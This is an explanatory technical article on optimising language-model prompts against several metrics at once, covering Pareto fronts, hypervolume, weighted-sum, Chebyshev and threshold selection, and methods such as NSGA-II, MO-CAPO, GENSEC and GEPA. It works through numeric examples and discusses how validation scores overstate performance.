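# Optimising language-model behaviour against several metrics at once: trade-offs, Pareto fronts and overfitting to validation sets

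## Comparing prompts and models on more than one metric

Multi-objective optimisation is the search for good options when several goals conflict. Developers of language-model systems face this problem whenever they judge a model on more than one metric, such as how often its answers are correct, how much they vary, how safe they are and what they cost. Often no option is best on every metric, so the developer has to find the options worth considering and choose among them. The developer also has to decide how much to trust the scores, because the questions used to pick the best option are often also used to measure it.

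Developers mostly adjust either the prompt or the model. The prompt is the instructions and worked examples sent to the model with each request. Changing the model means training its weights (the numbers inside the network) or altering sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is. A model with given weights and settings is a rule for producing answers, which researchers in reinforcement learning (training by reward) call a policy. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, treat prompts and weights as parameters of one system and look for the values with the highest expected score, so that they can compare a method that rewrites prompts with one that retrains the model. A "candidate" is one prompt or one policy under comparison.

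### The data behind the scores

Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Objective Prompt Optimization via Pure-Exploration Bandits*, define a prompt's performance on a metric as its expected value over the tasks that come in and the answers the model samples for them. Developers can't measure this value exactly, so they estimate it by averaging over some dozens or hundreds of items, and it matters a good deal what else those items have been used for.

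The usual practice is to divide the items into three sets. The training set supplies the material for improvement. When a developer trains weights, it drives the updates; in prompt search it is often called the feedback set, and it supplies failures for another language model to read before that model rewrites the prompt. On the validation set the developer scores the resulting candidates and decides which to keep. The test set stays out of both jobs until the end, when the developer runs the chosen candidate on it to learn how good it really is. (Some papers say "development set" or "selection set" for validation set.)

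GEPA, the prompt optimiser of Agrawal and colleagues, shows how the first two sets are used together. The program runs a prompt on a small batch of feedback items, gives the transcripts and scores to a language model that proposes a revision, and reruns the batch with the revised prompt. If the revision scores better on the batch, the program scores it on the whole validation set. When the budget runs out, the program returns the prompt with the best validation average. *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* (2026) describes the same arrangement used on clinical text, where the model that rewrites the prompts never sees the validation items or their answers.

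Experiments are also easier to interpret when feedback and validation use separate items. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) first ran a prompt-improvement loop that took its example failures from the validation items. Enlarging the validation set therefore changed both the precision of the comparison and the information that the rewriting model received. For their main study, they took the failures from a separate pool of 256 items, compared candidates on 16, 64 or 256 other items, and measured the results on 600 more.

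A random split can be inadequate when tasks are related. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) uses several questions from each source article, so a prompt tuned on one question could also do better on others from the same article. Each topic is therefore assigned to only one set, giving 24 training tasks and 24 validation tasks over 12 topics each, and 500 test tasks over 254 topics. Training and validation sets smaller than the test set are fairly typical of prompt search, where every validation item requires a model call for every candidate. *MO-CAPO* (Büssing, Schlager and colleagues, 2026) uses 300 items for optimisation, 100 as a pool of worked examples to put into prompts, and 500 for the test.

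A validation set also becomes less reliable as more decisions are based on it. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026), a study of a data-analysis agent, used the same 80 validation tasks to set a threshold, check corrections to the scoring and compare designs. Such comparisons favour designs that happen to suit those 80 tasks, so the paper treats all its validation figures as optimistic. The study ran its 80 test tasks once, under a plan fixed beforehand, and then treated them as no longer valid for a fresh test.

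### Dominance, the Pareto front and hypervolume

Suppose a team has five prompts for a task with many right answers, such as proposing test cases for a piece of code. It samples ten answers per item with each prompt and records accuracy (the share of answers that are correct) and diversity (the share of the ten that are distinct, averaged over items). We treat these scores as exact for now.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Diversity |
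|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.78 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| E | 0.68 | 0.50 |

One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every metric and strictly better on at least one. If $\mu_j(x)$ is the score of candidate $x$ on metric $j$, with higher scores better, then $x$ dominates $x'$ when $\mu_j(x) \ge \mu_j(x')$ for all $j$ and $\mu_j(x) > \mu_j(x')$ for some $j$. (Many papers minimise instead, and flip the signs.) C dominates E, with 0.70 against 0.68 on accuracy and 0.72 against 0.50 on diversity, so there is no reason to use E if only these two metrics matter. Among the other four, candidates with higher accuracy have lower diversity, so none dominates another. Their scores form the Pareto front.

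The name honours the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, although Francis Edgeworth had described the idea earlier, as Emmerich and Deutz (2018) point out in *A tutorial on multiobjective optimization*. They stress that dominance compares options without any further information about preferences. That is why almost everyone can accept it, and also why it cannot rank A against D.

Whether a prompt is on the front depends on which other prompts have been tried. Only C dominates E, so if the team had never written C, E would be on the front. A front built from the prompts a team has tried is therefore an approximation to the best attainable one. Errors in the scores also affect it. *Mind the Gap* (Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates that a front member on the validation set can turn out to be dominated on fresh data.

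The P in GEPA stands for "Pareto", but GEPA builds its Pareto front over validation items rather than metrics. It finds the prompts that do best on at least one item, drops the dominated ones, and picks the next prompt to revise from the rest. This keeps a variety of approaches in the search, but the optimiser still aims at a single average score, and its front doesn't show trade-offs between metrics such as accuracy and diversity.

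Researchers most often compare whole fronts by hypervolume, the area (or, with more than two metrics, the volume) of score space that a front dominates, measured from a fixed reference point. With (0, 0) as the reference, each prompt in the example covers a rectangle from the origin to its own scores, and the hypervolume is the area of the rectangles' union. Dividing the union into vertical strips gives this area. The first strip runs from accuracy 0 to 0.60 and is as high as D's diversity, 0.80, so its area is 0.480. The next runs from 0.60 to 0.70 at C's diversity, 0.72, and adds 0.072. B's strip adds 0.08 × 0.45 = 0.036, and A's adds 0.12 × 0.20 = 0.024. E adds nothing because its rectangle lies inside C's, so the total is 0.612.

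Hypervolume is one of the few summaries that strictly increase with any improvement in the sense of dominance, as Büssing and colleagues note. However, it depends heavily on the reference point. With the reference point at (0, 0), removing D would reduce the hypervolume by 0.048, the largest loss of the four prompts. If the reference point moves to (0.5, 0), because nobody would deploy a prompt with accuracy below one half, the total falls to 0.212 and removing D would reduce it by only 0.008, the smallest loss of the four. A hypervolume reported without its reference point is therefore close to meaningless. Even with the reference point, it measures how good the set is but doesn't show which member to use.

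### From a front to a choice

The team can ship only one prompt per product, so it must decide how to trade off the metrics. It can decide before the search, after seeing the Pareto front, or by alternating between searching and revising its preference. Deciding beforehand usually means scalarisation, which combines the metrics into one number.

The simplest scalarisation is the weighted sum. The team picks weights $w_j \ge 0$ that add up to 1 and chooses the candidate with the largest

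$$U(x) = \sum_j w_j\,\mu_j(x).$$

With weight $w$ on accuracy and $1-w$ on diversity, D wins for $w$ below 0.44, C wins from there to 0.72, and A wins above that. B never wins, because it beats A only when $w$ is below 0.68 and beats C only when $w$ is above 0.77. On a plot of the two metrics, candidates with equal weighted sums lie on a straight line, and increasing the sum moves that line outwards. The winner is the last candidate the line touches, so a candidate that lies below the straight line between two others cannot win at any weight. B lies below the line from A to C, which passes through diversity 0.512 at B's accuracy of 0.78, while B has only 0.45. A team that gradually raises the weight on accuracy will see diversity fall from 0.72 to 0.20 in a single step when the winner changes from C to A, and may conclude that no candidate lies in between.

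Because of dents like this, linear weights can miss most of a front. *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues, 2024) uses a small test problem in which a submarine trades the value of sunken treasure against the time it takes to reach it. Ten deterministic policies are Pareto-optimal, and the experiments reduce the problem to a bandit (a one-step choice among fixed options) with one option for each of them. The front has several dents, and only four of the ten policies are best under at least one choice of linear weights.

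The Chebyshev distance avoids this. The team fixes an ideal point $z^*$, for instance the best score that any candidate reaches on each metric, and chooses the candidate whose largest weighted shortfall from it is smallest:

$$d(x) = \max_j\; w_j\,\lvert z^*_j - \mu_j(x)\rvert.$$

The ideal point in the example is (0.90, 0.80), which combines A's accuracy with D's diversity. B falls short of it by 0.12 on accuracy and 0.35 on diversity. With weights of 0.7 on accuracy and 0.3 on diversity, these shortfalls become 0.084 and 0.105, and B's distance is the larger of the two, 0.105. The distances of C, A and D are 0.140, 0.180 and 0.210, so B ranks first. A weighted sum with the same weights ranks C first and B third.

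That holds for picking from a list of known scores, but training a policy towards a Chebyshev target is less dependable. In the multi-objective reinforcement learning experiments of *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025), agents with linear weights struggled to find the solutions in the dents in the front. Agents with the Chebyshev distance did substantially better but still missed some, and both kinds lost solutions they had found earlier in training. *GraphAllocBench* (2026) reports similar results for a smoothed version of the distance, which was more robust than weighted sums but still had trouble where a front was both dented and broken into pieces.

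Many people would not describe their goal in weights at all. They would say "the most accurate prompt with diversity of at least 0.4". Li and colleagues formalise this as the best feasible prompt, with one primary metric and a threshold $\tau_j$ on each of the others:

$$\max_x\; \mu_1(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mu_j(x) \ge \tau_j \ \text{ for all } j \ne 1.$$

Prompts B, C, D and E pass a threshold of 0.4, and B is the most accurate of them. Elsewhere the same device goes by the name of the ε-constraint method; *Multi-Criteria Inverse Robustness in Radiotherapy Planning Using Semidefinite Programming* sets it beside the weighted sum, which it recommends mainly for convex problems, those without dents. By moving the threshold a developer can visit every front member in turn:

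| Prompt | Wins the weighted sum when accuracy has weight | Has the smallest Chebyshev distance when accuracy has weight | Most accurate when required diversity is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | above 0.72 | above 0.83 | at most 0.20 |
| B | never | 0.64 to 0.83 | above 0.20, up to 0.45 |
| C | 0.44 to 0.72 | 0.21 to 0.64 | above 0.45, up to 0.72 |
| D | below 0.44 | below 0.21 | above 0.72, up to 0.80 |
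| E | never | never | never |

The weighted sum's failure to select B is not necessarily a fault, because the team could do better by randomising between A and C. If it used A with probability 0.4 and C with probability 0.6 for each question, average accuracy would be 0.78, the same as B's, and average diversity would be 0.512, so the mixture would dominate B. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) gives the general result that optimising weighted sums over all weights finds every Pareto-optimal policy if policies may randomise, but can miss some if they must be deterministic. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the related point that random mixtures reach outcomes that no deterministic policy can. B is therefore on the Pareto front only if the team must use one fixed prompt.

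There can be good reasons to rule out a mixture. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) gives the example of a dam, where a policy with some chance of opening the gates and draining the reservoir is unacceptable however good its other outcomes. Vamplew and colleagues distinguish between users who care about the average over many outcomes and those who care about a single outcome. A logistics company cares about the mean over its many deliveries, while a patient choosing a treatment cares about one result. With the mixture of A and C, four questions in ten get A's narrow range of answers. That is harmless if the team wants variety across a large pool of generated test cases, but useless to a customer who asks once and wants a varied list. B is a real option for that customer, but a team choosing by weighted sum would have missed it.

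Thresholds, however, are sensitive to errors in the scores. Vamplew and colleagues tested this on the ten-option problem by inflating the options' values before each choice, 1,000 times for each way of stating the goal. When every option was inflated equally, the ranking by weighted sum stayed the same, so the choices did not change. Choices by threshold were often wrong even with slight inflation, and Chebyshev choices fell in between. In one case, a policy that missed the time limit rose from eighth place to first. When each option was inflated by its own random amount, weighted sums were affected too, but considerably less than thresholds.

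Validation scores can be wrong because the items are unusually easy, which raises every candidate's score, or because some candidates get lucky on particular items. Suppose a team requires diversity of at least 0.5, and its validation items happen to add 0.06 to every candidate's diversity score. Candidate B, whose true diversity is 0.45, then scores 0.51, passes, and is selected for its higher accuracy. Setting thresholds with some margin makes this kind of mistake less likely.

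The right formulation depends mostly on what the user knows beforehand. Weights make sense when there is an exchange rate between the metrics. Büssing and colleagues add up input and output tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) using weights from price lists, for example 0.12 and 0.49 dollars per million for the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, so the sum is the total cost in dollars. Accuracy has no such list price. Their earlier method, CAPO, required users to fix a penalty on prompt length in advance, which they consider hard to do well, so MO-CAPO keeps accuracy and cost as separate objectives. The Chebyshev distance suits a user who can specify ideal performance and wants no metric to fall too far behind. A threshold suits a user with a requirement to meet, and Li and colleagues recommend it for safety-critical or regulated uses.

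A user who doesn't yet know their preferences can keep the whole front and choose later. Li and colleagues give the example of summarisation, where they plot prompts by brevity and by ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary, and improving one tends to worsen the other. Hardly anyone can say in the abstract how much overlap they would give up for a shorter summary, but it is much easier to choose among four actual prompts. The *Practical Guide* treats this as the case of an unknown utility function. If the user's eventual preference may be non-linear and only deterministic policies are acceptable, it requires the search to return the full set of non-dominated policies, since the user might want any of them.

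If the choice of preferences is postponed, the search must find and score several good candidates, where a fixed weight would have needed only one. As the number of metrics grows, fewer candidates dominate each other, so more of them end up on the front. Emmerich and Deutz describe an interactive approach as a compromise, in which the user looks at intermediate results and revises the preferences during the search. In the example, a team that began by requiring a diversity of at least 0.5 would get C, see that B was eight points more accurate, and might well decide that a diversity of 0.45 was enough.

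## Searching for a front of prompts

The example started with five existing prompts, but most teams start with one or two handwritten ones, and a program has to find the rest. Scoring uses most of the search budget, and most new prompts are no improvement. A search method must therefore produce promising prompts and drop poor ones before they use much of that budget.

### Evolutionary search with NSGA-II

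Most multi-objective prompt optimisers are evolutionary. They keep a population of prompts, write new ones by combining and altering the old ones, score the new ones, and discard enough prompts to bring the population back to its fixed size. A language model does the editing, because the random edits that classical evolutionary algorithms make to strings of numbers or symbols would turn a prompt into gibberish. The model reads two parent prompts, writes a child that merges them (crossover), and then rewords the child (mutation).

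When prompts are scored on a single metric, the search can sort them and discard the lowest, but several metrics don't give a single order. The usual substitute is NSGA-II, a selection procedure that Kalyanmoy Deb and colleagues published in 2002. It begins with non-dominated sorting. The algorithm labels all the prompts that no other prompt dominates front 1 and sets them aside. It then labels the prompts that are non-dominated among the remainder front 2, and continues until every prompt has a front. In the example, A, B, C and D make up front 1 and E is alone in front 2. The algorithm then adds whole fronts to the next generation, best first, until it reaches one that doesn't fit.

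To decide which members of that front get the remaining places, NSGA-II uses crowding distance, which measures how much empty space surrounds a prompt on the front:

$$CD(x) = \sum_j \frac{\mu_j(x_+) - \mu_j(x_-)}{\mu_j^{\max} - \mu_j^{\min}}$$

Here $x_+$ and $x_-$ are the neighbours of $x$ when the front's members are sorted by metric $j$, and the denominator is the range of that metric. The prompts at the two ends have only one neighbour each, so by convention they get an infinite distance and the search always keeps them.

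Suppose the example has room for only three prompts. NSGA-II keeps A and D because they are the ends of the front. B's crowding distance is (0.90 − 0.70)/0.30 + (0.72 − 0.20)/0.60 = 1.53, and C's is (0.78 − 0.60)/0.30 + (0.80 − 0.45)/0.60 = 1.18, so NSGA-II drops C. This is slightly odd, because B sits in a dent in the front, and removing C reduces the hypervolume measured from (0, 0) by 0.027, while removing B would reduce it by only 0.020. Crowding distance is quick to compute and keeps the front spread out, but it doesn't measure how good each compromise is.

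Büssing and colleagues list several prompt optimisers that use NSGA-II in this way. Some trade accuracy against prompt length, one generates stories with conflicting sentiments, and another looks for prompts that expose bias in chatbots. In *MOPrompt*, Câmara, Luz and colleagues (2025) use it in about its simplest form. They optimise prompts for labelling Portuguese film reviews as positive or negative, and their two metrics are the error rate and the number of tokens in the prompt. GPT-4o mini writes the starting prompts and does the crossover and mutation. The search runs for ten generations with a population of ten prompts. The researchers ran it for two models, Google's small Gemma-2B and Sabiazinho-3, which Maritaca AI built for Brazilian Portuguese. They compared it with their own version of EvoPrompt, an earlier evolutionary optimiser that considers only accuracy.

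| Model and prompting | Most accurate prompt on MOPrompt's front | Shortest prompt on MOPrompt's front | EvoPrompt's best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, no worked examples | 0.85 with 12 tokens | 0.79 with 10 | 0.87 with 19 |
| Gemma-2B, worked examples | 0.81 with 13 | 0.76 with 10 | 0.82 with 20 |
| Sabiazinho-3, no worked examples | 0.96 with 11 | 0.95 with 10 | 0.96 with 18 |
| Sabiazinho-3, worked examples | 0.97 with 11 | 0.96 with 10 | 0.97 with 16 |

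On Sabiazinho-3, MOPrompt's most accurate prompts dominate EvoPrompt's because they have the same accuracy and fewer tokens. On Gemma-2B, neither method dominates, since EvoPrompt's prompts are longer but also one or two points more accurate. Câmara and colleagues conclude that the multi-objective search consistently finds superior prompts, which is too strong for the Gemma-2B results. Still, the shorter prompts look sensible. One is just an instruction to determine whether the opinion is positive or negative, while EvoPrompt's counterpart adds a clause about whether the author shows approval or disapproval.

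MOPrompt is best read as a demonstration that its search method runs, because the trade-off it reports is hard to take seriously at this scale. Accuracy was measured on 100 reviews, so each review is worth one percentage point, and the standard error of an accuracy of 0.85 is about 3.6 points. On the Sabiazinho-3 fronts, the shortest prompt is only one token shorter than the most accurate one and gets one more review wrong. The paper also reports accuracy on the same 100 reviews that the search used. The token counts seem to cover only the instruction, because prompts with worked examples come out as short as those without. Cutting seven words from a call that also contains an entire film review saves very little money. Câmara and colleagues note that the language model sometimes kept producing similar prompts, which left some fronts sparse.

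### MO-CAPO: dropping weak prompts early

This approach uses prompt length as a measure of cost, which is a poor one, and wastes most of its budget by scoring every child prompt on every validation item. Büssing and colleagues designed MO-CAPO to fix both weaknesses.

Prompt length is a poor measure of cost because the model's answer costs money too. An instruction to reason step by step adds a few words to the prompt but may add hundreds to the answer. MO-CAPO therefore measures cost as the price-weighted sum of input and output tokens described earlier, averaged over items. Output tokens cost more because a model processes its input in parallel but generates its output one token at a time. At the prices Büssing and colleagues collected, an output token costs about four times as much as an input token for the three open-weight models in their experiments, and more than nine times as much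 for Claude Opus 4.6.

Nearly all of the effect came from the input weight. When the researchers set it to zero for one model, Qwen3-30B, prompts more than doubled in length on one task and more than tripled on another. Setting the output weight to zero hardly changed the quality of the fronts. Their explanation is that the search controls prompt length directly but affects answer length only through what the instruction asks for. So although MO-CAPO counts the length of both the prompt and the answer, it mainly influences prompt length, which MOPrompt also counts.

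To save on scoring, the program divides the 300 validation items into ten blocks of 30. It starts with ten instructions, attaches between zero and five worked examples to each, and scores all ten on the same randomly chosen block. The prompts that no other prompt dominates on that block become the first front. From then on, each round goes as follows:

1. The program picks two parents. For each, it draws two prompts at random and keeps one. A front member beats a non-member, and between two front members the one with the larger crowding distance wins.
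2. A language model merges the parents' instructions and rewords the result. The child's worked examples come from those of its parents, and the program may add one or remove one. It makes four children per round in this way.
3. The program scores a child on a single block and compares it with the nearest front member on the same block. If that member dominates the child, scoring stops there.
4. Otherwise the child moves on to further blocks, up to all the blocks on which every front member already has scores. A child that gets this far enters a comparison with the whole front, and any prompt that is now dominated leaves it, including older members.
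5. After dealing with each child, the program scores the front member with the fewest blocks on one more. The evidence behind the front therefore grows during the search.

Rejected children can stay in the population as possible parents, because a population of only front members would soon lose its variety. When the population exceeds ten, the search first removes prompts that are not on the front, starting with those that have been scored the least.

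Step 3 compares the child only with the nearest front member because, on 30 items, any front member may look better than the child by luck. If the child had to survive a comparison with every member, it would have many chances to be rejected wrongly. Büssing and colleagues took this argument and the mechanism from MO-SMAC, a method for tuning the settings of algorithms.

The rule is still rough. Suppose the nearest member answers 25 of the 30 items correctly at a cost of 60 dollars per million calls. A child that gets 24 right at 65 dollars is rejected over a single item. But a child that costs less than its nearest member can't be rejected at this stage, however many answers it gets wrong, because a member has to be at least as cheap to dominate it. Early rejection therefore favours cheap prompts. After the first comparison, the program makes another early one only if the child's averages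 have improved since the last. If the child's scores are getting worse, the program runs it on all the shared blocks before comparing it again. This protects the child against one unlucky block but wastes some calls.

### What early rejection buys

The experiments use three models (GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3-30B and Mistral-3.2-24B) and four tasks: GSM8K (school mathematics problems), Subj (telling subjective sentences from objective ones), AG News (sorting news articles into four topics) and MBPP (short Python programs, scored by the share of tests they pass). For each of the twelve model-task pairs, Büssing and colleagues ran every optimiser with three random seeds and measured the results on the 500 test items. Each run could use up to 7.5 million tokens with the model under test.

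The most informative comparison is with a baseline that uses NSGA-II and the same crossover and mutation but scores every child on all 300 items. The main difference is that MO-CAPO rejects candidates early. It scored the average candidate on about three blocks, or 90 items, and so tried up to 5.7 times as many candidates with the same budget (234 against 41 with Qwen3-30B on GSM8K). With GPT-OSS-120B on GSM8K, the baseline used 2.5 million tokens, a third of its budget, to complete its first round, while MO-CAPO needed about 300,000. In eleven of the twelve pairs, MO-CAPO reached 80% of its own final hypervolume with a smaller share of the budget than the baseline needed to reach 80% of its own.

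Trying several times as many candidates evidently didn't make the final fronts several times better. On a measure that averages over many possible preferences between accuracy and cost, MO-CAPO was best in eight pairs and the baseline in three. In the last pair, Mistral on AG News, the starting prompts beat both. Most of the fronts held up fairly well on the test items, although the reduced scoring might have been expected to make them fragile.

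Searching for a whole front could produce a less accurate best prompt than searching for a single prompt. To check this, the researchers took the prompt with the highest validation accuracy from each method and measured its accuracy on the test items. CAPO and GEPA each return a single prompt, and GEPA optimises only accuracy here.

| Task | Model | Best starting prompt | CAPO | GEPA | MO-CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
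| GSM8K | GPT-OSS-120B | 0.495 | 0.871 | 0.857 | 0.893 |
| GSM8K | Mistral-3.2-24B | 0.463 | 0.752 | 0.571 | 0.751 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-30B | 0.540 | 0.665 | 0.659 | 0.662 |
| Subj | GPT-OSS-120B | 0.741 | 0.858 | 0.870 | 0.869 |
| Subj | Mistral-3.2-24B | 0.673 | 0.932 | 0.813 | 0.919 |
| Subj | Qwen3-30B | 0.754 | 0.909 | 0.775 | 0.885 |
| AG News | GPT-OSS-120B | 0.856 | 0.869 | 0.863 | 0.867 |
| AG News | Mistral-3.2-24B | 0.859 | 0.844 | 0.860 | 0.848 |
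| AG News | Qwen3-30B | 0.850 | 0.900 | 0.870 | 0.885 |
| MBPP | GPT-OSS-120B | 0.072 | 0.169 | 0.253 | 0.257 |
| MBPP | Mistral-3.2-24B | 0.304 | 0.331 | 0.318 | 0.320 |
| MBPP | Qwen3-30B | 0.329 | 0.381 | 0.360 | 0.369 |

MO-CAPO ranks second on average, behind CAPO and ahead of GEPA, but the differences among the three are not statistically significant. This is weak evidence that they perform equally well, because with six methods and twelve pairs, the test can only separate methods whose average ranks differ by about two places. The scores in the table are better evidence that MO-CAPO is competitive. CAPO is ahead of MO-CAPO in eight pairs, but never by more than 2.4 points, and MO-CAPO is ahead of GEPA in ten. Part of MO-CAPO's lead over GEPA may come from the worked examples, which GEPA does not add to its prompts.

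In return for that small loss in top accuracy, the developer gets a choice of prompts along the rest of the front. In one setting that Büssing and colleagues plot, EvoPrompt, which changes only the instruction, found prompts that were cheap to run but had middling accuracy, CAPO found accurate but expensive ones, and MO-CAPO found both kinds and several in between. The number of worked examples often explains much of the spread. One of MO-CAPO's fronts included prompts with zero to three examples, and each example makes every later call more expensive.

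### Choosing from a fixed pool

Sometimes the prompts already exist, perhaps because a language model wrote a hundred of them, and the task is to find the good ones without scoring them all thoroughly. Li and colleagues treat this as a bandit problem. Each prompt is an option ("arm"), and trying it once means running it on one randomly drawn item and recording a score for every metric. The total number of tries is fixed. Only the final choice counts, so trying a bad prompt uses up a try but has no other penalty. Researchers call this version of the problem pure exploration.

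Li and colleagues eliminate prompts in rounds, so that the better prompts get more tries. One of their schedules, sequential halving, splits the tries equally between rounds and keeps about half of the prompts after each. With 100 prompts and 1,000 tries, there are seven rounds of about 143 tries, which leave 50, 25, 13, 7, 4, 2 and finally 1 prompt. The first round has fewer than two tries per prompt, but in the last round the two remaining prompts get about 71 each. An equal split would give every prompt ten tries, however badly it performed.

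Their algorithm for finding the best prompt above a threshold, GENSEC, estimates both metrics for every surviving prompt at the end of each round. It first lists the prompts that appear to meet the threshold, ordered by the primary metric, and then the others, ordered by how close they come to the threshold. It keeps the top of this list and discards the rest. Ranking the failures by closeness is sensible in early rounds, when a prompt may have missed the threshold through bad luck on a single item.

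How hard is it to find the right prompt? Li and colleagues answer with a gap for each rival $x$ of the best feasible prompt $x^*$:

$$\Delta(x) = \min\big\{\max(\tau - \mu_2(x),\ \mu_1(x^*) - \mu_1(x)),\ \ \mu_2(x^*) - \tau\big\}$$

The inner maximum measures how clearly the rival loses, either by missing the threshold $\tau$ or by scoring lower on the primary metric. The last term is the margin by which the best prompt itself clears the threshold. If this margin is small, a little bad luck makes the best prompt look infeasible, however weak its rivals are. For $K$ prompts, $B$ tries in total and $d$ numerical features describing each prompt, they prove that the chance of missing $x^*$ is at most

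$$48\lceil \log_2 K\rceil \exp\!\left(-\frac{c}{dH}\left\lfloor\frac{B}{\lceil \log_2 K\rceil}\right\rfloor\right), \qquad H = \max_{x \ne x^*} \frac{1}{\Delta(x)^2},$$

where $c$ depends on the noise. The chance of error falls exponentially with the budget, at a rate that depends on the square of the smallest gap.

In the running example with a required diversity of 0.40, the best prompt is B, which clears the threshold by 0.05. Every other prompt is ruled out by a larger margin, so the smallest gap is 0.05 and $H$ is 400. If the team raises the requirement to 0.44, B is still the best prompt, but its margin shrinks to 0.01 and $H$ rises to 10,000, so the same guarantee takes 25 times as many tries. If a team can choose its threshold freely, it is better not to set it just below the diversity of a prompt it likes.

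The proof assumes that each metric is a linear function of the prompt's features, but the two versions of GENSEC in the experiments don't rely on this. One ignores features and uses plain averages, dropping prompts one at a time. The other turns each prompt into a list of numbers with an embedding model, trains a small neural network to predict the scores from those numbers, and uses sequential halving. With the network, testing one prompt also informs the estimates for similar prompts, which should help most when each prompt has been tested only once or twice. The theorem doesn't cover the network version, so only experiments support it.

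To find the whole front, Li and colleagues use a related algorithm, GENPSI, which differs in its elimination step. It computes a gap for each prompt, which measures how far the prompt is from changing its status. For a dominated prompt, the gap is the smallest amount that, added to all of its metrics at once, would stop it being dominated. E trails C by 0.02 on accuracy and 0.22 on diversity, so its gap is 0.02. For a front member, the gap reflects how near it is to being dominated, to dominating another member, or to losing its advantage over a prompt outside the front. Prompts with large gaps are easy to classify, so the algorithm can classify them early and use its remaining tries on close comparisons such as C against E.

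Li and colleagues tested both algorithms on summarisation, using single-sentence summaries from XSum and longer ones from CNN/DailyMail. Llama 3 wrote 200 prompts for each dataset, and the researchers removed irrelevant ones by hand and cut the pool to 100. The metrics are ROUGE and a brevity score that falls from 1 to 0 as the summary's length rises from a lower limit to an upper one. In the threshold task, a method's score is the ROUGE score of the prompt it chose if that prompt reaches at least 90% of the required brevity, and zero otherwise. The table gives averages over 20 seeds for 100 prompts, with a mean of ten tries per prompt.

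| Model and dataset | Threshold task: equal tries | GENSEC, averages | GENSEC, network | Front hypervolume: equal tries | GENPSI, averages | GENPSI, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B, XSum | 0.044 | 0.143 | 0.147 | 0.113 | 0.122 | 0.122 |
| Llama-3-8B, XSum | 0.141 | 0.154 | 0.157 | 0.152 | 0.157 | 0.161 |
| Gemma-7B, CNN/DailyMail | 0.015 | 0.032 | 0.072 | 0.134 | 0.141 | 0.141 |
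| Llama-3-8B, CNN/DailyMail | 0.018 | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.163 | 0.175 | 0.172 |

Li and colleagues' main result is that GENSEC recovers more than 80% and 90% of the best feasible prompt's score, against 20 to 50% for equal tries. Those figures come from the two pairs where GENSEC had the largest advantage, Llama 3 on CNN/DailyMail and Gemma on XSum. With Llama 3 on XSum, equal tries did nearly as well. With Gemma on CNN/DailyMail, all the methods mostly failed, and at five tries per prompt the averaging version of GENSEC scored below equal tries (0.015 against 0.045). In a pool of 50 prompts drawn from the same 100, GENSEC scored 0.167 with averages and 0.153 with the network, so the larger pool presumably contained good prompts that the search missed. Li and colleagues describe their methods as robust in the harder settings, but this case contradicts that.

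The very low scores for equal tries are mostly zeros, which occur when the chosen prompt writes summaries that are too long. This probably happens because ROUGE and brevity conflict. Prompts that break the length limit tend to have higher ROUGE scores, and with ten noisy tries each, a few of them will seem to meet the limit and rank at the top of the list.

Mistakes matter less when finding the front than in the threshold task. In the table, GENPSI's hypervolume is 4 to 8% higher than that of equal tries. GENPSI reaches roughly 90% of the true front's hypervolume, while equal tries reaches the low to middle 80s. A method that picks a near neighbour of the right prompt loses little hypervolume, but it may fail the threshold task completely. Adaptive scoring therefore matters most when the team has a hard requirement, and even then a hundred prompts can be too many for a thousand tries.

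Neither algorithm writes new prompts, so the result can be no better than the best prompts in the pool. MO-CAPO's blocks likewise limit the evaluation of prompts that will probably lose, but its search also writes new prompts.

### GEPA's front over items

GEPA also uses a Pareto front to decide where to search, but builds it over validation items. Agrawal and colleagues introduced this front because greedy search, which always revises the prompt with the best average score, tends to find one decent approach early and use up the budget on fruitless variations of it.

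GEPA instead draws the next parent at random from the front, with probability proportional to the number of items on which a prompt is best or tied for best. Suppose there are eight items, and prompt P solves items 1 to 6, Q solves items 1 to 5, and R solves only items 7 and 8. Greedy search would always revise P. GEPA drops Q, because P solves everything Q does and one more, and then picks P with probability 3/4 and R with probability 1/4. R has a low average score, but it contains some idea that P lacks, and a revision of R may keep that idea while solving the other items.

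Agrawal and colleagues compared the rule with two alternatives on four tasks, using Qwen3 8B and leaving the rest of the program unchanged. The starting prompts scored 48.8 on average. Always revising the best prompt (greedy search) raised this to 54.9, keeping the best four prompts as candidates (beam search) gave 54.0, and GEPA's rule gave 61.3. On one of the tasks, the instruction-following benchmark IFBench, greedy search ended six points below the starting prompt. For systems with several prompts, GEPA can also merge two lines of descent by taking the better version of each prompt. This raised the average slightly with GPT-4.1 Mini and lowered it with Qwen3 8B, which the researchers attributed to how the merging was timed and budgeted.

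When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average validation score, regardless of the rest of the front. In the example, that is P, unless a descendant has overtaken it. How far this average overstates performance is a separate problem. Most of the budget goes on validation scoring, and Agrawal and colleagues suggest scoring on subsets as future work. MO-CAPO does roughly this with its blocks.

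GEPA reports two scores that are easy to confuse. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* distinguishes the validation score, which belongs to the best single prompt, from the "valset pareto frontier" score, which takes the best prompt for each item separately. In the example, the best single prompt scores 0.75, while the frontier score is 1.0 because P solves every item that R does not. To reach 1.0 in use, the team would have to know in advance which prompt suits each question. The frontier score is useful when the items themselves are the problems to solve, as when GEPA searches for fast code for a given list of functions, because the team can then keep the best answer to each.

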